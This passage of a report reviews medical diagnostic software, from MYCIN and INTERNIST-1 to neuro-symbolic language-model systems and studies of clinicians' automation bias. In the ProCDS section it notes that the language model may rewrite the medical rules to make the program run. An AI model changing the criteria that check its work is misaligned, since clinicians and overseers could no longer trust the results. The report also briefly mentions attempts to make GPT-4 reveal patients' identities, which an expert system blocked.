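| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the highest-rated specialist by two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases. The test is therefore good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists, but not that it prescribed better. The raters also disagreed a lot. In one of MYCIN's three failures, it prescribed only penicillin, as did four of the eight raters, while the other four wanted a second drug as well.

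Like MYCIN, the physicians who originally treated the patients never missed a treatable organism, but they prescribed more drugs than MYCIN did. In six cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. MYCIN received complete summaries that someone else had prepared, so the test did not measure how well it would have worked with information typed in by a busy physician.

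### INTERNIST-1: ranking diseases by what they explain

MYCIN gathered evidence for and against the organisms on a fixed list. INTERNIST-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, fit the definition of abduction more closely because it scored diseases by which findings they explained and which they left unexplained. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base with over 500 diseases and about 3,550 possible findings.

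Its builders rated how strongly each finding suggests a disease, how often the disease produces the finding, and how important it is to explain the finding at all. The program converted these ratings into points:

| Rating | Finding that the disease explains | Expected finding that is absent | Finding left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
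| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has jaundice, spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin and a history of alcoholism. These findings add 4, 10 and 10 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis. Most patients with the disease have a fever, so if this patient has none, the score drops by 15. If the patient also has a finding of medium importance that the disease does not explain, the score drops by another 10, to −1. A negative score did not rule the disease out, because only the gap between the scores of competing diseases mattered. The program settled on a diagnosis when its score was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor's.

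INTERNIST-1 decided which diseases compete by comparing what each one failed to explain. The earlier patient had a fever, a cough and chest pain. Pneumonia explains all three, while flu doesn't explain the chest pain. Adding flu to pneumonia therefore explains nothing more, so the two compete. Flu and a rib fracture each explain something that the other doesn't, so the program would allow for both.

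After diagnosing a disease, INTERNIST-1 set aside the findings that disease explained and repeated the process with the rest. A set-covering program instead looks for a combination of diseases that together explain the findings. Working on one disease at a time took less computation, but INTERNIST-1 could not withdraw a diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it.

### The tests of 1982 and 1994

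Miller and colleagues tested the program on 19 cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, with 43 major diagnoses among them, that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. They compared the program's diagnoses with those of the hospital's clinicians and of the physicians who discussed the cases for the journal.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
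| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Incorrect diagnoses | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 found 58% of the diagnoses, the clinicians 65% and the discussants 81%. The program also made slightly fewer incorrect diagnoses than either group. But Miller and colleagues had reviewed 42 cases and excluded 23 because the knowledge base lacked at least one major diagnosis. The program could not have solved those cases completely, so its results on an ordinary series of patients would probably have been worse. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

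INTERNIST-1's most frequent error, which occurred six times, was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it used hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, to explain low potassium in the blood. Low potassium can help bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. Its disease profiles did not distinguish causes from effects. The program also had no representation of time and little of anatomy. In another case, it diagnosed a liver tumour because it could not tell whether the liver or the pancreas was pressing on the stomach.

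*A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) traces the INTERNIST-1 project back to 1971. The project later produced QMR, which ran on personal computers. Physicians could ask QMR for possible diagnoses and consult its knowledge base as an electronic textbook.

*Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared QMR with three other programs, Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians prepared 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program, and none of the four was best on every measure. On average, each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts considered relevant but had not thought of. These programs were therefore more useful for reminding a physician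 of possibilities than for making the diagnosis.

### What Bayesian networks repaired

INTERNIST-1 counted related findings twice. Patients with a high level of conjugated bilirubin, a yellow pigment, in their blood usually also have bilirubin in their urine, but each finding added points to the same liver diseases. Miller and colleagues proposed adding intermediate states, such as "abnormal bilirubin metabolism", between the diseases and the findings. MYCIN's formula for combining rules also counted related findings twice.

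A Bayesian network, also called a belief network, does this within probability theory. It is a diagram whose arrows usually run from causes to effects, with a table that gives the probability of each item for every combination of its direct causes. The probability of a complete state of the patient is the product of the matching entries:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ).

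Suppose that 10% of comparable patients have a liver disease, and that blood bilirubin is high in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. A high blood level then raises the probability of the disease to 50%. Suppose also that bilirubin appears in the urine of 95% of patients with a high blood level and 5% of other patients. If the urine test is positive too, a program that treats it as separate evidence would raise the probability to 86%. In a network with arrows from the disease to the blood level and from the blood level to the urine, the probability stays at 50%, because the urine test adds nothing once the blood level is known.

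Networks also handle competing explanations without special rules. A rash of tiny bleeding spots suggests the bacterium *Neisseria*, but leukaemia can cause the same rash, so MYCIN's rule needed an extra condition to exclude patients with leukaemia. In a network with arrows from both causes to the rash, evidence of leukaemia automatically lowers the probability of *Neisseria*. Likewise, in the burglar alarm example described earlier, the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 10% to 36%, and news of an earthquake brings it back down to 10%.

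Heckerman and Shortliffe concluded in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that belief networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors and are a promising way to build practical systems. But belief networks require more numbers. A finding with five possible causes needs a table of 32 probabilities unless the designer simplifies it. In 1976, MYCIN's developers considered using prior probabilities but kept certainty factors, mainly because the program was already performing well. Some of them also preferred to ask experts for only one number per rule.

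### Why good scores did not lead to wide use

MYCIN's developers intended to test it on hospital wards but never did. According to their retrospective, *Major Lessons from This Work*, they retired its knowledge base on infectious diseases in 1978, the year before the meningitis results appeared in a medical journal.

Building and maintaining a knowledge base took too much work. INTERNIST-1's took 15 person-years to build and still covered only about 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. Medical knowledge also kept changing. In one of the meningitis cases, the recommended drug combination had appeared only in recent journals, not yet in textbooks. MYCIN's rules included it because specialists kept updating them. Without those updates, its advice would soon have become outdated.

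New rules could also interfere with old ones. Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules, gave many of them factors below MYCIN's threshold of 0.2, so several had to succeed before the program accepted a conclusion. Two rules worth 0.1 combine to 0.19, just below the threshold, and a third brings the total to 0.27. Adding one weak rule could therefore activate every rule that depended on the conclusion. In 1976 emails, Clancey objected that such rules were not really independent pieces of knowledge. A colleague, Jan Aikins, doubted that a physician in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the system. Aikins also passed on a warning that specialists elsewhere would disagree with Stanford's numbers.

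Entering a case into INTERNIST-1 or MYCIN was slow, so neither program fitted easily into a ward round. In a sample consultation, the user of INTERNIST-1 typed 50 findings that were present and 15 that were absent, using the program's own vocabulary, before it asked its first question. MYCIN asked for its information one question at a time, and in one published excerpt the consultation is still in progress at question 23.

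Yu and colleagues left open whether physicians would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and what its legal implications would be. A physician who followed a computer's bad advice could not be sure who would be liable.

### The rules that survived

Simpler programs did better. Miller (1994) argued in *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems* that many simple systems were already in use, so the lack of any single widely used diagnostic system gave a misleading picture of the field.

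Hospital records now contain thousands of if-then rules. An alert might warn a physician who prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. A computable guideline links several rules so software can compare a patient's care with published recommendations. Because both use data that staff have already entered, and each rule covers a narrow situation, they avoid much of the work that MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 required.

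The main problem is that clinicians dismiss so many alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites studies linking decision support to reductions of up to 81% in medication errors among hospital patients, but it also cites override rates above 90%. False alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter.

Override rates vary widely with the kind of alert. In an older study by Karen Nanji and colleagues, summarised in HealthExec's *Study*, clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 53%. They overrode 85% of suggestions to switch to a drug on the approved list and 78% of alerts with advice related to kidney function. Reviewers judged about half of all the overrides appropriate.

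More recent figures come from *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. These alerts appear when a clinician prescribes certain painkillers to a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of such drugs. From 2020 to 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), and the rate changed little from year to year. The rate was 4% in emergency departments and 57% among rheumatologists. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken this type of painkiller before and 4% for those who had not. A clinician may reasonably expect a patient to tolerate a familiar drug, though the figures do not show whether that was the reason.

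Some alerts are badly designed, with rules that do not fit the situation even though the software follows them exactly. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check the medicines a patient takes at home, which also appeared when outpatient staff opened the record. Another alert, about suicide risk, responded to any diagnosis of depression on the patient's problem list instead of the reason for the current admission.

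An override rate alone therefore does not show whether clinicians are ignoring good advice. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that clinicians may be responding to a duplicate message, dealing with a known exception, or making a justified clinical decision. It recommends that hospitals also record why clinicians override alerts and what happens to the patients afterwards.

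## What is the evidence for neuro-symbolic systems in medicine today?

MYCIN's users had to answer its questions one at a time. A language model can read the findings from clinical notes. Most current neuro-symbolic systems in medicine pair a language model with a rule base, an expert system or a knowledge graph. These combined systems usually do better than the language model alone, sometimes by a wide margin. But most tests have used past records, exam questions or invented cases. Several measured how well a system reads a report or follows a guideline, which is easier than diagnosing a patient.

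### Four degrees of symbolic control

*Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies and sorts the systems by how much control the symbolic component has over the language model's output.

| Design | What the symbolic component does | Median gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured output | Receives facts that the model has extracted, but cannot reject them | 9% | 7.7–9.9% |
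| Rule-guided generation | Supplies rules or approved terms in advance | 16% | 3.1–82.0% |
| Knowledge retrieval | Finds relevant facts in a knowledge graph and adds them to the prompt | 26% | 3.7–125.6% |
| Iterative validation | Checks the model's answer and can reject it | 40% | 5.3–60.5% |

Each gain is relative to a baseline that the study chose, so a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% counts as 20%.

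Only iterative validation gives the symbolic component a veto. It works as a loop:

1. The language model drafts an answer from the patient's data.
2. The symbolic component checks the draft against the knowledge base.
3. If it finds no violation, the system returns the draft.
4. If it finds one, it adds the errors to the prompt, and the model writes a new draft.
5. After a fixed number of failed checks, the system abstains and gives no answer.

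Suppose the model recommends tetracycline for a six-year-old, and the knowledge base contains MYCIN's rule against giving that drug to young children. The symbolic component rejects the recommendation and reports the broken rule, and the model then suggests a different antibiotic. The system will return the new drug if it breaks no stated rule, even if it doesn't work against the infection.

The loop takes time and money. Gorenshtein and colleagues report delays of 2 to 88 seconds per query, and one study found that costs rose a hundredfold. But rules can save money if they run before the model. In a study of 197,761 clinical notes, filtering the notes with 99 hand-written rules before GPT-4o read them cut calls to the model by 70% without missing any relevant information.

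### Testing the review's figures

Gorenshtein and colleagues conclude that systems perform better when the symbolic component is given more authority, but their data are too mixed to support this. The percentage gains they report combine accuracy, F1 scores, a two-point score for following guidelines and a measure of "faithfulness" to sources. These gains also depend heavily on the starting point. One system for diagnosing a sleep disorder cut its error rate from 17.4% to 0.5%, which counts as a 20% gain in accuracy. A system for sorting patients' messages by urgency raised its F1 score from 0.27 to 0.88, which counts as a 226% gain.

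The 40% median gain for iterative validation appears to come from only four studies, with gains of 5%, 20%, 59% and 61%. The review is inconsistent about which studies count as iterative validation. It discusses the study with the 5% gain under knowledge retrieval, and excluding that study would raise the median to 59%. It also lists a liver-disease system with a 15% gain among those that verify answers in a loop, and adding that system to the four would lower the median to 20%.

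The four studies also did very different things. One diagnosed the sleep disorder, one answered medical exam questions, and two extracted information from text. One of those two, *NSSC* (García-Barragán, Sakor and colleagues, 2024), aimed to recognise medical terms in cancer notes and link them to standard vocabulary. Its system had the 61% gain and the hundredfold cost.

The review, which is a preprint, contradicts itself in other places:

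- **Largest gain:** the text gives 125.6% and a table gives 226%, both for the message-sorting system. A baseline of 0.39 instead of 0.27 would produce 125.6%, so the two figures may come from different comparisons.
- **Typical gain:** the text reports a median of 21.9% from 14 comparisons. The table contains 15 percentages, and their median is 17%.
- **Risk of bias:** the text rates all 21 studies as high risk, mostly because of weak statistical analysis. The table rates 15 as low risk and six as high.

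The bias ratings may differ because the standard changed. The stated method does not normally penalise a study for failing to check the calibration of its probabilities, but the text gives that omission as a common reason for a high-risk rating.

The evidence therefore doesn't support the ranking of the four designs, or any single figure for how much rules help. The classification is still useful because it identifies what determines the final output when the model and the rules disagree. Every numerical comparison in the table favours the neuro-symbolic system, but researchers are less likely to publish a system that did no better than its baseline. The individual studies show more clearly what the systems can do.

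### Sleep apnoea: 99.5% against 82.6%

Tan, Li and colleagues built ProCDS to assess obstructive sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep (*Prolog-Driven Rule-Based Diagnostics with Large Language Models for Precise Clinical Decision Support*). A language model turns medical guidelines into rules and a patient's record into facts. Prolog then derives the result by backward chaining. On the records of 1,797 patients, ProCDS was 99.5% accurate, compared with 82.6% for GPT-3.5 with chain of thought.

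GPT-3.5 was a weak baseline. It did slightly better without chain of thought, at 85.2%, and a fine-tuned BERT, an even older language model, reached 92.2%. The lead over the best alternative was therefore about seven percentage points, not 17. Newer models can do a lot in this field without rules. *Assessment of frontier Large Language Models in sleep medicine* (Patel, Contractor and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 and Grok-4 on 79 published cases and 897 exam questions and found high accuracy for both. Nobody seems to have tried them on the ProCDS records.

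The source of the correct answers is a bigger problem. Tan and colleagues wrote 14 rules, which experts validated, and classified a patient as high-risk if at least three held. If these classifications also served as the correct answers in the test, as the paper's description suggests, a program that read every record correctly and applied the three-rule threshold would score 100%. The test would then measure how accurately ProCDS extracts facts, not whether it can recognise sleep apnoea in patients whom the rules misclassify.

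When the records were complete, the retry loop raised accuracy only slightly, from 99.4% to 99.5% with Llama 3 and from 99.0% to 99.6% with GPT-3.5. It helped more when Tan and colleagues deleted some information, raising Llama 3's accuracy from 84.9% to 91.4%. They describe deleting two items from the records of 10% of patients, which should lower accuracy by at most about 10 points. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 14 points, so the description of this test is probably incomplete.

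ProCDS is also less able to reject the language model's output than the review's loop is. It retries when Prolog reports an error or cannot reach a result, and the language model may then rewrite the rules as well as the facts. A hospital using such a system would need to save every version of the rules, because the model might get the program to run by changing a medical criterion.

### Extracting facts from scan reports

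*Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports* describes a system for nuclear medicine, which uses radioactive tracers to produce images of the body. GPT-4 extracts candidate facts from the written reports, and a rule-based expert system checks them. According to Gorenshtein and colleagues, the combination had an F1 score of 1.00 on 206 reports, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4 alone, and recorded the full chain of reasoning for every result. The expert system also blocked every attempt to make GPT-4 reveal patients' identities.

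This is the most convincing of the three cases for a symbolic veto, but the system does not diagnose anyone. It works from findings that a physician has already written after interpreting the scan. Its rules encode the standard system for describing how far a cancer has spread, so they are explicit and change slowly, but experts still needed 18 months to write them. The sample is also small for a claim of near-perfection. If the system made no mistakes in 206 reports, its true error rate could still be about 1.5%.

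### Gallbladder disease: is the test circular?

*Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts* (Ekingen and Ucdal, 2026) tested a system for acute cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash each propose an answer, and a knowledge graph built from the international Tokyo Guidelines 2018 can reject answers that violate the guidelines' criteria.

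The guideline's rules are easy to follow by hand. Suppose a patient has tenderness in the upper right abdomen, a temperature of 38.6 °C and a white blood cell count of 19,000. One local sign and one general sign of inflammation are enough for a "suspected" diagnosis. An ultrasound showing a gallbladder wall 5 mm thick makes the diagnosis "definite". A white cell count above 18,000 makes the case moderate (Grade II), and kidney failure would make it severe (Grade III). An auditor can check each step against the published guideline.

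The system answered 29 of 30 multiple-choice questions correctly (96.7%). Ten surgeons averaged 82.3%, ten gastroenterologists 78.7% and ten emergency physicians 71.0%. All the patients were hypothetical. With only 30 questions, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be as low as about 83%, close to the surgeons' average.

The comparison is partly circular. The expert panel that set the correct answers used the same Tokyo Guidelines as the system's rules, and a panel member had checked the rule base. A physician who departed from the guidelines for a good reason would therefore lose a mark. But the language models still had to interpret each case, and 17 of the 30 questions concerned other conditions, such as gallbladder polyps and cancer, which the acute cholecystitis criteria don't settle.

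Ekingen and Ucdal accept that the result reflects consistent use of encoded criteria and doesn't imply "global clinical superiority over human experts". It is reasonable evidence that the system can apply a guideline reliably. That has some value, since they cite studies in which physicians followed this guideline only 45% to 78% of the time. But the comparison with physicians doesn't show how much the rules added, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini might have scored nearly as well without them.

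### Recorded failures

Gorenshtein and colleagues also collected the failures that the 21 studies reported. The most common was outdated knowledge, which affected eight studies. A veto can make this problem worse. If a new drug becomes the recommended treatment but is missing from the knowledge base, a system that only retrieves facts may still suggest it, while a system that accepts only listed treatments would reject it every time and eventually abstain or recommend the old treatment.

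In seven studies, ordinary language was hard to link to medical concepts. In the liver-disease system, the phrase "liver gunk" matched nothing in the knowledge graph. A system cannot reason about a finding that matches no concept, so its trace may be valid at every step and still omit the symptom that mattered. Columbia DBMI's *Beyond the Guesswork* describes a newer neuro-symbolic agent that maps text to standard medical concepts, but even a good mapper will encounter unfamiliar expressions.

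In six studies, false statements from the language model got past the symbolic component. One system that used GPT-4 to build a knowledge graph about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, produced the claim "Sepsis caused by exercise". A check of form alone would accept this claim because it links a cause to a disease. If it stays in the graph, any program that later uses the graph can treat it as established knowledge.

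Language models may make it cheaper to keep the rules current. Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, attribute much of the cost of writing rules to repeated exchanges between developers and busy clinicians. They tested whether models could draft rules for triage. Kim and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, used a model to translate psychiatric diagnostic manuals into a logic program. Experts can read and correct such a program before anyone uses it, but they must check it for the same translation errors that affect Logic-LM and LINC.

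### Choosing the next test without a rule base

The studies so far gave the system all the information at once. A physician usually starts with a few symptoms, forms hypotheses and orders tests to distinguish between them. For the earlier patient with a fever, a cough and chest pain, a chest scan helps distinguish pneumonia from flu with a rib fracture, but taking the temperature again does not, because both would cause a fever.

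Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a simulation of this process. The player sees a short summary and has to ask for every further finding, and each test adds to the total cost. Their system, Microsoft's MAI-DxO, has no medical rule base. Instead, one language model plays five physicians. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, the second picks tests that distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth controls costs, and the fifth checks for consistency.

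| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels with o3 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Organising o3 into a panel saved a lot of money but made it only slightly more accurate. In one case, a hospital patient had swallowed hand sanitiser. Working without the panel, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and confirmed the diagnosis at a cost of $795.

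The physicians were generalists who could not look anything up, so their score understates what a hospital can do. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports newer results that *Science* published in October 2026. MAI-DxO scored 83%, while physicians scored 22% without references and 36% when they could use textbooks and the internet. On a set of emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that the benefit of the panel depends heavily on the underlying model and is limited in emergency cases. The 2025 simulation included no healthy patients, so it could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there.

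Rule-based programs are not obsolete, however. HospiMedica's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease* (2025) describes a study in which DXplain, one of the four programs that Berner and colleagues compared in 1994, beat ChatGPT and Gemini. The study also found that the two kinds of program could complement each other.

### Adding an explicit score

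Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches directly in *GraphDx*, which uses a language model to talk to the patient and a knowledge graph to rank diseases. For each disease, the graph labels findings as hallmark, common, rare or nearly impossible, and each label has a weight *w*. A finding adds *w* to the disease's score if it is present and subtracts λ*w* if it is absent, where λ is a fixed penalty. If a hallmark has a weight of 2, a common finding has a weight of 1 and λ is 0.5, a disease with cough as its hallmark and fever as a common finding scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for a patient with a cough but no fever. INTERNIST-1 used a similar points system.

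GraphDx then rates each test by the value of the findings it could settle, divided by

1 + cost × invasiveness.

A test with a value of 6, a cost of 5 and an invasiveness of 2 scores 6/11, or about 0.55. A simpler test with a value of 3, a cost of 1 and an invasiveness of 1 scores 1.5, so GraphDx would suggest it first.

The table shows the share of successful diagnoses and the average cost of tests in 200 simulated consultations drawn from real hospital records.

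| Language model | Model alone | MAI-DxO | GraphDx |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.8%, $737 | 45.0%, $1,497 | 83.0%, $341 |
| Kimi-k2 | 54.2%, $1,041 | 45.0%, $957 | 79.3%, $658 |
| Llama-3.3 | 50.3%, $1,164 | 30.8%, $1,820 | 82.2%, $712 |

MAI-DxO did worse here than the plain language models, although Nori and colleagues found that it improved every sufficiently capable model they tried. The GraphDx team ran their competitor's system themselves, on models that may follow its complicated instructions poorly, so this isn't a fair test of MAI-DxO at its best.

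A second experiment, with Llama-3.3 on 200 cases from medical exams, gives better evidence about the symbolic part because the model stayed the same. On its own, the model succeeded in 65.7% of cases. It succeeded in 71.5% with a summary of a graph it had made up, and in 77.5% with the real graph. Adding the explicit scores and test ratings raised the success rate to 88.3%. Language models played the patients and graded the answers, but human experts agreed with the grader on success or failure in 94.8% of the cases they reviewed.

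In GraphDx, the language model makes the final decision, and its prompt describes the graph's suggestions as "HINTS, not truth". The scores therefore accurately record how the graph ranked the diseases, but not necessarily why the system chose its diagnosis. Because the graph can't veto a diagnosis, the system can still reach the right one when the disease is missing from the graph. In a test of such cases with DeepSeek-V3, GraphDx averaged 7.65 points out of 10, compared with 6.66 for the model alone.

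MAI-DxO is harder to audit than GraphDx because it can request any information in free text. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) makes this criticism and restricts a system to a fixed hierarchy of evidence. A reviewer can then see which kinds of evidence the system used and skipped, but the system can't ask an unexpected question like the one about hand sanitiser.

### Evidence from real patients

Language models without a rule base have advanced further towards clinical testing. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, an OpenAI model made a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The cases included patients a Boston hospital had already treated, and the researchers graded the diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In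 real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). The model did not influence anyone's care.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE with 100 patients. The patients described their symptoms to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, while a physician watched and could intervene. No chat had to stop for safety reasons. For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Evaluators who didn't know the source rated AMIE's lists about as highly as the physicians', but found the physicians' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective.

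The 90% figure may be slightly too high. The physicians received AMIE's list before the appointment, and in 52 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE's suggestions could have influenced the diagnoses it was later scored against. The study also had no control group and excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental-health complaints, so it shows that such a chat is feasible under close supervision but not that it improves patients' health.

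No prospective trial of a neuro-symbolic diagnostic system appears to have been published, even on AMIE's small scale. The review's table classifies all 21 studies as retrospective, experimental or methodological. Microsoft has announced a hospital study of MAI-DxO with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the results so far do not establish any effect on patients. A comparable trial of a symbolic veto would give some clinicians a language model and others the same model with the veto, and would count both the harmful suggestions the veto stopped and the correct ones it blocked.

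## Do visible reasoning steps help clinicians and regulators catch errors?

A trace helps catch errors only if someone reads it, understands it and acts on it. In experiments, clinicians often followed wrong AI advice, sometimes even when an explanation showed what was wrong. Most of these experiments used highlighted images or text from a language model, so they are only indirect evidence about symbolic traces. US and EU rules require information that a person could review, and a symbolic trace supplies part of that information.

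### An explanation that showed the fault

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

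Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how that changed, in percentage points.

| AI advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With explanations, clinicians regained about two of the eleven points they had lost with the biased model. That difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a benefit of up to seven points. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could see this evidence of a fault, but it rarely changed their answers.

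Someone viewing a highlighted image has to work out what the model concluded from the bright area. A physician would probably find it easier to reject a written rule such as "if bone density is low, then pneumonia", but Jabbour and colleagues did not test such rules.

Highlighting the parts of an image that influenced an AI's prediction may add little, even when the prediction is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw the highlighting. The second increase was not statistically significant.

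### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), researchers first described it in aviation. The review also reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

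| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and a real product might be wrong less often, so the figures don't show how much harm automation bias causes in a clinic.

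Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

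NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting the AI was optional and that about 70% of participants did so. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice, but not that flawed advice is worse than no advice.

### Written reasoning for radiologists

In the most relevant trial, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's answer in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

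| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without AI.

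Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. It helped more than the list did, but not more than the diagnosis alone, because radiologists who saw the steps followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. The step-by-step group was 7.2 points more accurate than the diagnosis-only group, partly because it received better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its steps and in 15 when it did not.

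An advantage remained after statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. It disappeared when the comparison was limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, though this excluded the cases where format could matter most. The trial is therefore good evidence that presentation matters but weak evidence that reading the steps helps people catch mistakes. GPT-4 also wrote the steps itself, and they may not match the computation that produced its answer.

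The list's poor result matters for abductive programs because they naturally produce lists of explanations. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so physicians stop considering others. If so, a list of hypotheses could worsen the "best of a bad lot" problem by making readers less likely to think of a disease it omits. The list was about 209 words long and the step-by-step argument about 189, so length alone does not explain the difference.

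GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. The radiologists rejected about 70% of its wrong step-by-step diagnoses, but also 6% to 9% of its right ones. If those rates held for a system that was right in 95 of 100 cases, radiologists would reject three or four of the five wrong diagnoses and about six to nine right ones. A more accurate system therefore needs a trace that directs attention more precisely to the few real errors.

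### Why a faithful trace may not help

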